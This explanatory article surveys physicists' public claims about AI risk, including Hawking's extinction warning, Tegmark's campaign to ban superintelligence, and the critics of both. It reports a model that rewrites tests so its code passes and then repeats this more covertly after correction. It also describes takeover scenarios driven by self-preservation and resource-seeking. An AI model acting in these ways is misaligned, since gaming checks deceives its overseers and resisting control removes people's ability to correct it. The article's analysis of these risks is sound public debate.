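# Physicists' public pronouncements on artificial intelligence and its dangers

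## Who these physicists are and what they have claimed about AI

Physicists have made some of the best-known public statements about artificial intelligence (AI), and their statements conflict. Roger Penrose has argued since 1989 that computers cannot be conscious, Stephen Hawking warned in 2014 that AI could end humanity, and Michio Kaku told television viewers in 2023 that the fear of chatbots was misguided. Others have left physics and now build AI systems. Hawking and Kaku never worked in AI research, but far more people have heard their opinions than have read a paper by an AI researcher. Their reach raises the question of how much people can learn about AI from physicists, and on which points.

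### The main speakers

- 1989: Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford and later a Nobel laureate, published *The Emperor's New Mind*. Its thesis, as Times Higher Education's *The ascendancy of man* put it in a profile some years later, was that computers can never emulate consciousness. The book won support and drew criticism.
- May 2014: Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Stephen Hawking*, a newspaper article prompted by the film *Transcendence*, wrote that to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be humanity's worst mistake ever. Three of the four authors were physicists: Hawking, Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. Stuart Russell was the only AI researcher.
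- December 2014: Hawking gave the interview behind the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, still the most famous statement by any physicist on the subject.
- 2014 onwards: Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. He was still at it in November 2026, when the institute released *What Rogue AI Bot Swarms Reveal About Losing Control (with Max Tegmark)*.
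- August 2023: Michio Kaku, a theoretical physicist and a prolific populariser of science, told CNN (2023) that chatbots would benefit society and that people dwelt too much on the negative side.
- December 2023: Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist who had become co-founder and chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, addressed a United States Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios". Kaplan's co-founder Dario Amodei also trained in physics.
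- March 2026: Neil deGrasse Tyson, the astrophysicist who directs the Hayden Planetarium in New York, closed a public debate there by calling for a treaty against building AI that outstrips all human intelligence. A clip of the speech circulated widely, according to TechRadar's *That branch of AI is lethal*. In September he was the subject of TMZ's *Neil deGrasse Tyson Says Not All A.I. Is Bad* (2026), where he argued against pulling the plug on AI as a whole.

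Tyson's two statements are compatible, because in March he also wanted the rest of AI to continue for purposes such as new medicines.

### Four terms

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, which can then answer questions, write code and act as an agent (carry out a task over many steps on someone's behalf). A neural network is a program made of many simple arithmetic units, and the strengths of the connections between them determine what it does. During training, the network predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the connections slightly to make the right continuation more likely. The procedure repeats this over an enormous body of writing. At Tyson's debate, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, described the result as "next-word prediction across a very large number of words" and said that this single idea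 had led to systems that can begin to reason (transcript in the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos*, 2026). OpenAI's ChatGPT made the technology famous.

Superintelligence means AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, but speakers use the word loosely. Giella (2026) writes in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that it usually means an intellect beyond human capability. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, told Tyson's audience that he meant AI better than the best humans at every mental task. Schmidt, on the same stage, defined it as more intelligence than all humans have combined. A machine could meet Soares's definition and fall well short of Schmidt's, so two people might give different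 dates for superintelligence while expecting the same machines.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Such a collapse could happen without anyone dying. InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026) reports an interview in which Tegmark raised such a case, where people might live on under machines that run the planet but keep their place only as long as they were useful or caused no trouble. He compared this to how people keep horses but destroy ants that get in the way. Hawking and Tegmark both advised the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge.

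AI safety is research on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm their makers did not intend. The museum panel discussed a small example of unintended behaviour, in which a programmer asks a model for software that passes certain tests and the model rewrites the tests to make them easier. When the programmer objects, the model agrees that this was not what the programmer wanted, then does it again a little less visibly. This is a nuisance on a laptop, but much of AI safety concerns what the same tendency would do in a system with more ability and more access.

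### Five kinds of claim

These physicists disagree less than they seem to, because they are sometimes answering different questions. Their claims fall into five kinds: what physics permits, when something will happen, what a mind is, what present systems do, and what governments should do. Evidence for or against one kind of claim is often irrelevant to another.

In an interview with *The Guardian*, quoted by MIT News, Tegmark said "as a physicist" that intelligence is a kind of information processing by moving elementary particles, and that no law of physics rules out machines more intelligent than humans. Physicists are experts on those laws, but physics has not established his premise about intelligence. Penrose, who knows the same laws, rejects the idea that computation is all there is to a mind. Even if the premise is right, it follows only that such machines are physically possible,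 which is also true of many machines that nobody has managed to build.

In his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, submitted to the Senate, Kaplan (2023) said that AI might have an impact comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions, and that this could start "perhaps in the coming decade". The claim is heavily hedged, but it includes a timeframe, so people will be able to judge by the end of 2033 whether it held. In the BBC interview, Hawking also forecast machines that redesign themselves ever faster, but he gave no date, which makes his warning much harder to check.

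Penrose thinks the name "artificial intelligence" is wrong and would prefer "artificial cleverness". "Intelligence requires consciousness," he said in an interview that TubeGraph summarises, and he holds that consciousness is not computational. This is a view about what the word "intelligence" should mean, so no exam result can refute it. Exam results do matter to his further thesis that conscious understanding lets mathematicians do things no computer can do.

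Kaku, by contrast, was describing present systems when he called chatbots "glorified tape recorders". He said they take snippets of human writing from the web, splice them together and pass the result off as their own, and that they cannot tell true from false. An advantage of this claim is that anyone with access to a chatbot can test it, but claims about present systems go out of date quickly. Giella reported that in November 2026 Levent Alpoge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had reached by guiding the company's model Claude. There was no earlier proof on the web for Claude to splice.

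In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, read the statement at the start of a debate between Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball. Whether the prohibition is good policy depends partly on facts about AI. It also depends on whether rival states would comply and how much benefit people are willing to give up to avoid a danger of uncertain size, and physics experiments can't answer either of those questions.

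Someone could consistently believe that physics permits superintelligence, that it will not arrive this century, and that a treaty against it would be a waste of effort. Public statements tend not to separate such claims. In his closing speech in March 2026, Tyson moved within a minute or so from a lesson of the Cold War to a forecast that people will come to the table as the dangers become "more and more real", and then to a treaty.

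### Why physicists get a hearing

Fame is the plainest reason: the BBC had asked Hawking about the new software he used to speak, and his answer about the fate of the human race became news around the world. Prestige helps too, since many people regard physics as the most fundamental science and expect a good physicist to see to the bottom of other subjects. Then there is the memory of the atomic bomb. Physicists built it and some of them campaigned to control it, so the public already knows the figure of the physicist who warns about a technology; Tyson drew on that memory when he argued that fear of mutual destruction had brought the nuclear powers to the table. Lastly, the mathematics of machine learning is close to that of statistical physics, and in 2024 John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won the Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks. (Tyson, mentioning Hinton's prize on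 stage, first thought it was the one for chemistry.)

Of these, only the mathematics gives any reason to think that physicists might be right, though Wilczek has offered another. In *Ecology of Intelligence*, he opened a talk on the future of mind by granting that he was a theoretical physicist, and called the topic "not entirely inappropriate" for one because minds need physical platforms. His example was Moore's law, the decades-long growth in the number of components on a chip, which he considered central to everything AI had achieved. This is a fair point about hardware, but it explains little about what the machines will do with it.

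### Epistemic trespassing

The worry about such speakers is what philosophers call epistemic trespassing, which means passing judgment on questions in a field where one lacks the necessary expertise. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) defined expertise as having enough of the field's evidence to answer its questions responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence, so an outsider can lack either or both. His leading example is Linus Pauling, the chemist with two Nobel Prizes who insisted that large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Another is Tyson, for his remarks on the uselessness of philosophy. Ballantyne faults trespassers for their confidence, not for looking into questions beyond their competence. Those who realise they are trespassing have a reason to lower their confidence, unless they can show that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that their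 own evidence already settles the matter, or that their skills carry over. He thinks they can seldom show any of these. The better remedies are to acquire the missing expertise, retreat to a narrower question, or work with people who know the other field.

Whether a physicist who speaks about AI is trespassing depends on the physicist and the claim. Kaku's account of how chatbots work looks like a fairly clear case of trespassing, because knowing theoretical physics doesn't help anyone tell whether a language model splices snippets. Tegmark is harder to classify. By November 2025 he had focused his research on AI for eight years, according to Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025), and expertise in Ballantyne's sense depends on evidence and skill, not on a degree. Kaplan has an even stronger claim to expertise on how language models behave. But neither man's research makes him an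 authority on treaties. An outsider can also avoid trespassing by speaking conditionally, because Ballantyne counts a statement of the form "if the other field shows this, then that follows" as part of the speaker's own field. Tegmark's claim about the laws of physics holds up in that form: if intelligence is information processing, no known law forbids more of it than humans have.

The largest question, whether AI endangers humanity, also belongs to no single field. Ballantyne calls such questions "hybridized", meaning that answering them responsibly takes evidence or skills from two or more fields. This one needs computer science and probably economics, political science and some philosophy, so a computer scientist who answers it alone may be trespassing as well. In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics writer Noah Smith asked who gets to define the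 boundaries of expertise. The objection has some force here because the people inside the presumed boundary disagree. On the museum panel, Soares expected superintelligence to be lethal, while Cynthia Rush, a Columbia statistician who studies the foundations of machine learning, found it hard to see how something that was "still math at the bottom" could become so dangerous, at least in the short term.

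### Where the speakers part

Rush's remark raises the first of three questions that divide the physicists, which is whether capability requires understanding. Tyson replied to her that the human mind, at its base level, is just neurons firing. If capability does require understanding, and machines cannot have it, their abilities will reach a limit and the gravest warnings lose their basis. If it does not, a machine could outdo people at planning or weapons design while understanding nothing, and no one would be safer even if Penrose were entirely right about consciousness.

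The speakers also disagree about whether physicists predict the course of AI well. Tyson told the audience he had once thought no computer would ever match people at chess. That is only slight evidence against his foresight, but other physicists have put dates on their predictions, and some of those dates have passed, so those predictions can be checked.

Wilczek thinks training in physics gives a person some standing to judge AI, while Ballantyne's argument puts the burden of proof on the physicist. Either view is harder to apply because knowledge and independence do not always go together. Kaplan knows the systems from the inside, but he helps run a company that sells them. Tyson has no such post, though he began the debate by disclosing that he had joined a class action against Anthropic over nine of his books, which he said the company had pirated to train its models.

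## Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end humanity

In December 2014 Hawking told the BBC that "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". He gave only a sentence or two of reasoning in the interview, but he had been explaining that reasoning in public since 1998 and continued to do so until his death in 2018. Some of it comes from physics, but his conclusion depends mostly on claims about AI, which AI researchers disputed within days of the interview.

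### Twenty years of one warning

In *Science in the Next Millennium*, Hawking told a White House audience in 1998 that computers were still less complex than an earthworm's brain. But their speed and complexity were doubling every 18 months, and he expected the doubling to continue until they were about as complex as a human brain. He reasoned that if complicated molecules can make people intelligent, then equally complicated circuits can make computers act intelligently, and such computers could "presumably" design better ones. He didn't sound alarmed, and he thought people would redesign their own DNA in the meantime.

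Three years later he told the German magazine *Focus* that there was a "real danger" of computers becoming intelligent and taking over. He now thought genetic engineering was too slow, because it takes about 18 years to see what a changed gene does to a person. He wanted direct connections between brains and computers instead. Several newspapers reported only that he wanted people to alter their DNA to keep ahead of the machines. Angelica (2001), in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, obtained the original English from Hawking and blamed the misquotation on translation into German and back.

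Hawking gave the most careful version of his warning in a spring 2014 article with Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek. They began with weapons that choose their own targets, moved on to economic upheaval, and then discussed machines that might out-invent researchers and out-manipulate leaders. In the short term, they wrote, the effect of AI depends on who controls it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". They complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the risks, and compared this to hearing that aliens would arrive in a few decades and simply promising to leave the lights on. They asked for more of that research but did not ask anyone to stop building AI.

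The BBC's report included little of this. In it, Hawking said that primitive AI had been very useful, but that a machine able to match humans would "take off on its own", and that people, held back by slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete". Journalists drew on films, and *Artificial intelligence* (Ingham and Mollard, 2014), a report for the news agency AFP, opened with the murderous computer HAL 9000 and the Terminator.

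In October 2015, Hawking answered questions from Reddit users. He composed his answers over several weeks, at about 15 words a minute (UPI, 2015), so they were more considered than an interview remark. A teacher of AI complained that the media often presented Hawking's views as a belief in "evil AI". Hawking replied, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," as reprinted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015). He gave the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who doesn't hate ants but drowns them because their anthill is in the valley to be flooded. He also told readers not to trust anyone who claimed to know whether human-level AI would arrive in their lifetime.

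A year later he opened a research centre in Cambridge. At the opening, he said that there is "no deep difference" between what a brain and a computer can achieve, according to the transcript in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. He added that AI might develop "a will of its own" in conflict with ours, which partly revived the picture of AI he had corrected on Reddit.

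In Lisbon in November 2017, Hawking said that effective AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation. "Or the worst. We just don't know," he added, as quoted by Detrick (2017) in *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty*. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, had told the BBC in 2014 that nobody could know whether AI would help people infinitely, sideline them or conceivably destroy them. The BBC had presented Carpenter as one of the less gloomy voices, but in Lisbon Hawking listed the same outcomes in almost the same words. By then Hawking and Carpenter, one of his first critics, were describing the same uncertainty and differed only in which outcome they thought more likely.

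Hawking did not oppose AI research. Around the time of the Lisbon speech, he told *Wired* that AI might become a new form of life that outperforms humans, according to *Stephen Hawking Sounds the Alarm on Artificial Intelligence* (Price, 2017). In the same interview, he said that "we need to move forward" with AI while being mindful of its dangers (quoted on Slashdot, 2017).

His last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, was published posthumously in October 2018. *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (de Haldevang, 2018) highlighted its call for regulation. The chapter on AI, *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, repeats his analogies about aliens and ants nearly word for word. It also gives a good reason for starting early. People invented fire, "messed up repeatedly" and then invented the fire extinguisher, but with strong AI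 they might get only one chance.

### The argument, premise by premise

Put together from all these versions, the argument runs as follows:

1. Human intelligence comes from a physical brain that processes information.
2. No law of physics stops matter from computing better than a brain does.
3. A machine that is better than people at designing AI could improve its own design, and the improved machine could do so again.
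4. Biological evolution is too slow for humans to keep pace.
5. Therefore such machines would supersede humans.

Physics bears most directly on the second premise, which Tegmark also relies on. None of the critics below disputes this premise, but it shows only that such machines are possible.

The first premise is partly physics. Almost all scientists accept that the brain is ordinary matter, but Penrose disputes that information processing is enough for intelligence. Hawking criticised Penrose's alternative, and in the 2018 book he defended the premise using the example of an earthworm. He saw no significant difference between how a worm's brain works and how a computer computes, and he believed evolution implied that a human brain could not differ in kind from a worm's. Both steps are doubtful. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had already challenged the first in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence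 is a tool, not a threat* (2014), where he asked to see a simulation of a simple worm's brain that produced all the worm's behaviour. Against the second, gradual evolution can produce differences in kind, as it did when animals that could not fly evolved into birds.

The third premise, self-improvement, comes from outside physics. Hawking credited it to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. In 1965 Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

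The reasoning is valid, but its conclusion depends on how large the improvements are, which is left unspecified. If each generation of machines is 10% more capable than the last, then after 50 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as capable as the first. But if improvements get harder to find, so that the first redesign adds 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the total gain never gets much above 20%, however many redesigns follow. Only evidence about AI research can show which case is closer to the truth. Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist at the Australian National University, expected machines to run ever faster but thought an explosion of intelligence would not necessarily follow.

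The fourth premise is about biology and is sound. In the 1998 lecture, Hawking estimated that human DNA had gained about one bit of information a year over the last few million years, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Computers improve much faster than that. But people can become more capable in other ways, and Hawking himself suggested genetic engineering and links between brains and computers.

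Even if all four premises hold, humans could be superseded without dying out. Carpenter's middle possibility was that the machines would ignore us. The argument for extinction also needs a claim about what the machines would do, and Hawking supplied one on Reddit, crediting the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. He argued that an extremely intelligent AI would probably try to survive and acquire resources whatever its goal was, because both would help it reach the goal, and that humans might need the same resources. A machine could therefore do great harm without hatred. This reasoning applies only to machines that pursue goals persistently and whose makers fail to give them goals compatible with human survival, and physics has no bearing on either condition.

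### What Russell's name does to the charge of trespassing

Critics objected that Hawking did not work in AI. In Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), the author Ramez Naam wrote of Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk, "None of them are AI researchers." Rodney Brooks made the same complaint about Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees in a TechCrunch interview, excerpted in *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017). In the same interview, as reported in El Cronista, he said that people who work in AI know how hard it is to make anything work on a large commercial scale.

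The charge fits the BBC interview much better than the 2014 article. Russell co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which 1,200 universities use as a textbook, according to Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. He set out the case in three lines on his website, ending by asking what people could do now "to improve the chances of reaping the benefits and avoiding the risks". The article ends with nearly the same words, so its claims about AI probably owe a good deal to him. Ballantyne's recommended remedies for trespassers include working with someone who knows the other field. By May 2014, Russell was also on CSER's advisory board with Hawking and Tegmark (University of Cambridge, 2014).

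Still, Hawking had reached the core of the argument by 1998, and a physicist learns less from a co-author who agrees than from one who objects. One expert also can't speak for a whole field. Naam's article quoted several well-known researchers who thought the fears misplaced, including Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of research. Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, responded with a list of equally distinguished researchers who took the danger seriously. David McAllester, whose work influenced the chess computer Deep Blue, had called self-improving machines an "incredibly dangerous scenario". Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), expected that AIs "will not be under our control".

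Because both lists include such people, Hawking's lack of credentials settles very little. (Naam disclosed that he was not an AI researcher either.) It would matter more if Hawking had been very confident, since Ballantyne's objection is to overconfidence. Hawking was overconfident when he told the BBC that AI "would take off on its own", though "We just don't know" is not an overconfident claim.

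### The first replies

*Professor Murray Shanahan replies to Stephen Hawking*, an early response published by Imperial College London, presented Shanahan, the college's professor of cognitive robotics, as one of many academics with "a less pessimistic outlook". But he was hardly dismissive. The publisher's blurb for the book he was then writing called the singularity, the point at which machines overtake humans, "both an existential threat to humanity and an existential opportunity".

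The experts AFP interviewed were divided. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher, expected machines to surpass people eventually and saw "significant existential risks" in the transition. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI expert in Paris, called the warning "over the top" and said that Hawking had no data to show that technology would develop separately from humans. That was a fair criticism in 2014. Tony Cohn of Leeds University did not expect full AI in his lifetime, because machines lacked the common sense needed in messy surroundings. Allan Tucker of Brunel University argued that evolution gave people the motive to survive, and that it would be very hard to build into a machine. But by Omohundro's reasoning, nobody would have to build the motive in if surviving helped the machine to reach its goal.

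A reply in The Conversation sided with Hawking and traced the worry to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. In 1967 Solomonoff had called the dangers "very serious" and predicted that they would arrive suddenly, with researchers going from no experience of seriously intelligent machines to having one within about a month. Developers have instead had years of practice with increasingly capable language models. But Solomonoff's paper makes it hard to dismiss the warning as something outsiders brought into AI.

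Brooks published the fullest rebuttal three weeks before the BBC interview, in response to earlier alarms from people "in tech but not AI". He argued that a malevolent AI would need intentions of its own and a deep understanding of people, and that nobody knew how to build either. The Roomba steers around furniture and detects dirt, but it can't tell a person from any other obstacle and has no concept of a house. Brooks thought that with spectacular luck, machines might have "the intentionality of a lizard" in 30 years, and that anything more would probably take centuries.

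Brooks doubted that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, could teach a machine that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders, but any current chatbot can explain that. He also cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about human-level AI, which found that experts had predicted no differently from non-experts. He concluded that everyone was guessing. If so, his own estimate of "centuries" was also a guess, and AI researchers had no great advantage over Hawking in predicting the timing.

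Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, made a better argument, that people who see a machine perform one task well assume it has the general ability of a person with the same skill. An image program could correctly label a photograph of a baby and then give the same label to a grotesque collage of baby parts. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts based on a single impressive result, but it is less reassuring about a machine that performs well at nearly everything. A machine can outperform people without understanding the task, as the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov did.

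Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the most quoted reply. He told Splinter, for *The case against killer robots*, that he saw no "realistic path" to such a danger from the AI he and others were building. He said in the same interview that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* records the rest of the comparison, in which he said that people might be dying of pollution on a settled Mars in hundreds of years, but that it wasn't productive to work on that now. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he said, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!"

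Ng therefore accepted that the problem might become real, but disagreed with Hawking about when to start working on it. The answer depends on how long it will take to build such machines and how long it will take to learn to make them safe. If the machines are 40 years away and the safety work takes 10 years, waiting is reasonable, but if the work takes 50 years, it is already late. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), a two-author reply published by the World Economic Forum, put human-level AI further away than most AI scientists did, but estimated that the safety work would need several decades. Hawking likewise said on Reddit that the research should start now and not "the night before the first strong AI is switched on".

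Many of the other critics objected to a claim that Hawking did not make, at least in his more careful statements. Charlie Ortiz, head of AI at the software company Nuance, told Live Science that he saw no reason why more intelligent machines would want to destroy us. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, dismissed "dread predictions of computers suddenly waking up", in a passage that Naam quoted. Neither objection addresses Hawking's example of the dam and the anthill. Hawking is partly to blame for the confusion, since the BBC interview included nothing about goals.

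### Etzioni's survey and the rebuttal

Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to settle the matter by asking the experts. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are recognized for sustained contributions to the field, and 80 (41%) replied. The only question, recorded in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, was when "we will achieve" superintelligence, using Bostrom's definition of "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

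| Answer | Share | Respondents (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows and stressed that 92.5% of the experts thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never happen, as Inverse reported. He called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon". His *MIT Technology Review* article was headlined "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

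Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, that Etzioni had asked experts when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it posed a threat. Russell had taken part in the survey himself, and his answer of "more than 25 years" had placed him among the unworried. He and Dafoe noted that Etzioni could just as easily have grouped the answers to show that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. Bostrom had asked about harm in a survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or catastrophic for humanity.

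They were right about the main point, because an expert who expects superintelligence in 30 years and fears it would have ticked the same box as one who expects it in 500 years and doesn't care. The survey did show that very few of the fellows who replied thought superintelligence was close, but neither Bostrom nor Hawking had said it was. As Alexander acknowledged, Bostrom's figures also have a weakness, because researchers who take human-level AI seriously may have been more likely to reply.

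Dafoe and Russell also cited Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time. On 11 September 1933 he dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible even in their own field, though one case can't show that they usually are. It weakens the case for rejecting Hawking's warning on the authority of AI researchers.

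In his printed response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and maintained that claims about AI risk should rest on data.

### Martin Rees

Rees, the other physicist on Brooks's list, is a Cambridge cosmologist and a former Astronomer Royal. He helped to found CSER, and he appears with its staff in interviews on extreme technological risk published by the Templeton World Charity Foundation. AI is only one of the dangers that concern him. In *Our Final Century* (2003) he gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to 2100, largely because new technology, especially biotechnology, was giving small groups and even individuals the power to cause a catastrophe. That danger doesn't depend on machines becoming more intelligent than people, so it would be just as great if the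 argument about self-improvement were wrong.

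## Max Tegmark's campaign against building superintelligence

Max Tegmark began as a cosmologist and co-wrote the 2014 article about AI with Hawking and others. Hawking warned about AI alongside his other work, while Tegmark built an organisation to act on those warnings. Over twelve years, the organisation moved from asking for more safety research to asking for a legal ban on building superintelligence.

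### From research grants to a prohibition

Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute in March 2014. *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* lists four co-founders: Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Viktoriya Krakovna, an AI safety researcher; and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark. The institute launched that May with a public discussion at MIT, moderated by the actor Alan Alda. The discussion covered synthetic biology and personal genetics as well as AI, according to *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014). Wilczek spoke about near-term AI and autonomous weapons, and Tallinn about the long term.

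The institute first asked for research. In January 2015 it brought about 80 AI researchers, business leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics to Puerto Rico, and soon afterwards published an open letter on making AI "robust and beneficial". Tegmark drafted the letter with Russell and Daniel Dewey of Oxford. More than 5,000 people signed, including researchers at Google DeepMind and Facebook, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford. Elon Musk, who had been at the meeting, gave $10 million for research grants. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), adding that he agreed with them. None of the institute's later requests got results as quickly, but this one didn't require signers to give anything up or companies to change their plans.

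Two years later, a second meeting, at Asilomar in California, produced a set of principles. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* quotes one that warns against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Another says that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organisation. In 2017 the institute was still discussing what purposes superintelligence might be built for. In August 2018, California's legislature voted unanimously to support the principles, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Our history*.

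In March 2023, a couple of weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Fortune (2023) counted 1,100 prominent technologists and AI researchers among the signers, including Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total later passed 31,000. The laboratories kept training. Futurism's *Steves Unite* said the letter "pretty much did nothing" and noted that OpenAI had since released GPT-5. That is a fair judgment of the request, but the letter did introduce the subject to many people who had never heard of it.

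The statement of 22 October 2025 proposed a prohibition with no time limit, to be lifted only with scientific consensus and public support. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 initial signers. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; Wilczek and the astrophysicist John Mather, who like Hinton are Nobel laureates in physics; Prince Harry; Steve Bannon; and a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Futurism pointed out that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Musk did not sign. Their companies are among those that would have to obey the prohibition. Later totals are unreliable because the Future of Life Institute shows 134,015 signatures in its list of letters but 71,390 on the page for the *Statement on Superintelligence* itself.

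At the launch, Tegmark said that 95% of Americans opposed a race to superintelligence and that experts wanted a ban. The institute's own poll doesn't quite support the first claim. Hardin (2026) reported in the press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, that only 5% of Americans supported the existing lack of regulation, which leaves 95% who did not. A smaller but still clear majority, 64%, agreed with the statement's actual demand that nobody develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

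In January 2026 the institute convened a meeting in New Orleans to finish a much broader document. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles, including an off-switch for powerful systems, tests of chatbots for their effects on mental health, and criminal penalties for some executives. It repeats the prohibition on superintelligence almost word for word. Bengio, Bannon, the former national security adviser Susan Rice and more than 900 others have signed, as have 313 organisations. The signers include Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division and was not on the first list in October. When the declaration launched in March, Aguirre was the institute's president and chief executive, according to *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). The institute was by then spending up to $8 million on advertisements in five states.

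At the end of October 2026, L'Italiano's *«L'Ai è già fuori controllo». L'allarme di Tegmark, fisico del MIT* (2026) carried the headline of an interview Tegmark gave to *Corriere della Sera*. In the interview, he said that AI was already out of control, that Musk and Altman were trapped, and that the world had to intervene. The claim that AI is already out of control goes further than his usual argument that people can still prevent a loss of control.

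### The argument

Tegmark set out most of that argument in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. The title refers to three stages of life, which expanding.mind's outline of the book, also titled *Life 3.0*, summarises in terms of hardware and software. Bacteria and other simple organisms get both their bodies (hardware) and their behaviour (software) from evolution. People also inherit their bodies but learn much of their behaviour. Life in the third stage could redesign both.

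Tegmark's argument starts from substrate independence, the claim that intelligence depends on the pattern of information processing, not on the material that carries it out. A chess program makes the same moves on a phone as on a laptop if both run the same calculation, and he holds that intelligence in general works like this. If he is right, nothing about carbon or living cells gives people a permanent advantage over machines. The material still affects how fast a computation runs and how much energy it takes.

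Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. This lets him set aside whether machines have feelings, since a machine that is better than people at winning wars or making money is more intelligent in those respects even if it experiences nothing. Under this definition, no single number can measure intelligence, and calling a machine "more intelligent than humans" is incomplete unless someone specifies the goals. The important goals for his argument are those that bring power, such as persuading people, planning and breaking into computers.

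In the last step, control passes to the more capable party. In an October 2026 interview with the physicist Brian Keating, which InternetUA reported, Tegmark complained that people who expect humans to stay in charge never explain how. Humans would have to control billions of machines that think faster and better than they do and share what they learn almost instantly. He imagined robots that decide to cover California with data centres. When residents resist the demolition of their houses, the robots treat them as an obstacle and justify their response as self-defence. As in Hawking's example of the dam and the anthill, the harm doesn't require hatred. Tegmark also asked why people should agree to give up control at all, which is a serious question even for someone who expects the machines to be kind.

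This last step is also the easiest to doubt. Humans dominate other animals largely because they are more capable, but no other animal designed humans, chose what they learned or owned the buildings they lived in, whereas AI companies have this kind of control over their systems. Shareholders control engineers who are far better at engineering than they are, but the law protects the shareholders and the overall gap in ability is modest. Experiments are needed to find out how much control would survive a larger gap, and Tegmark has helped to run some.

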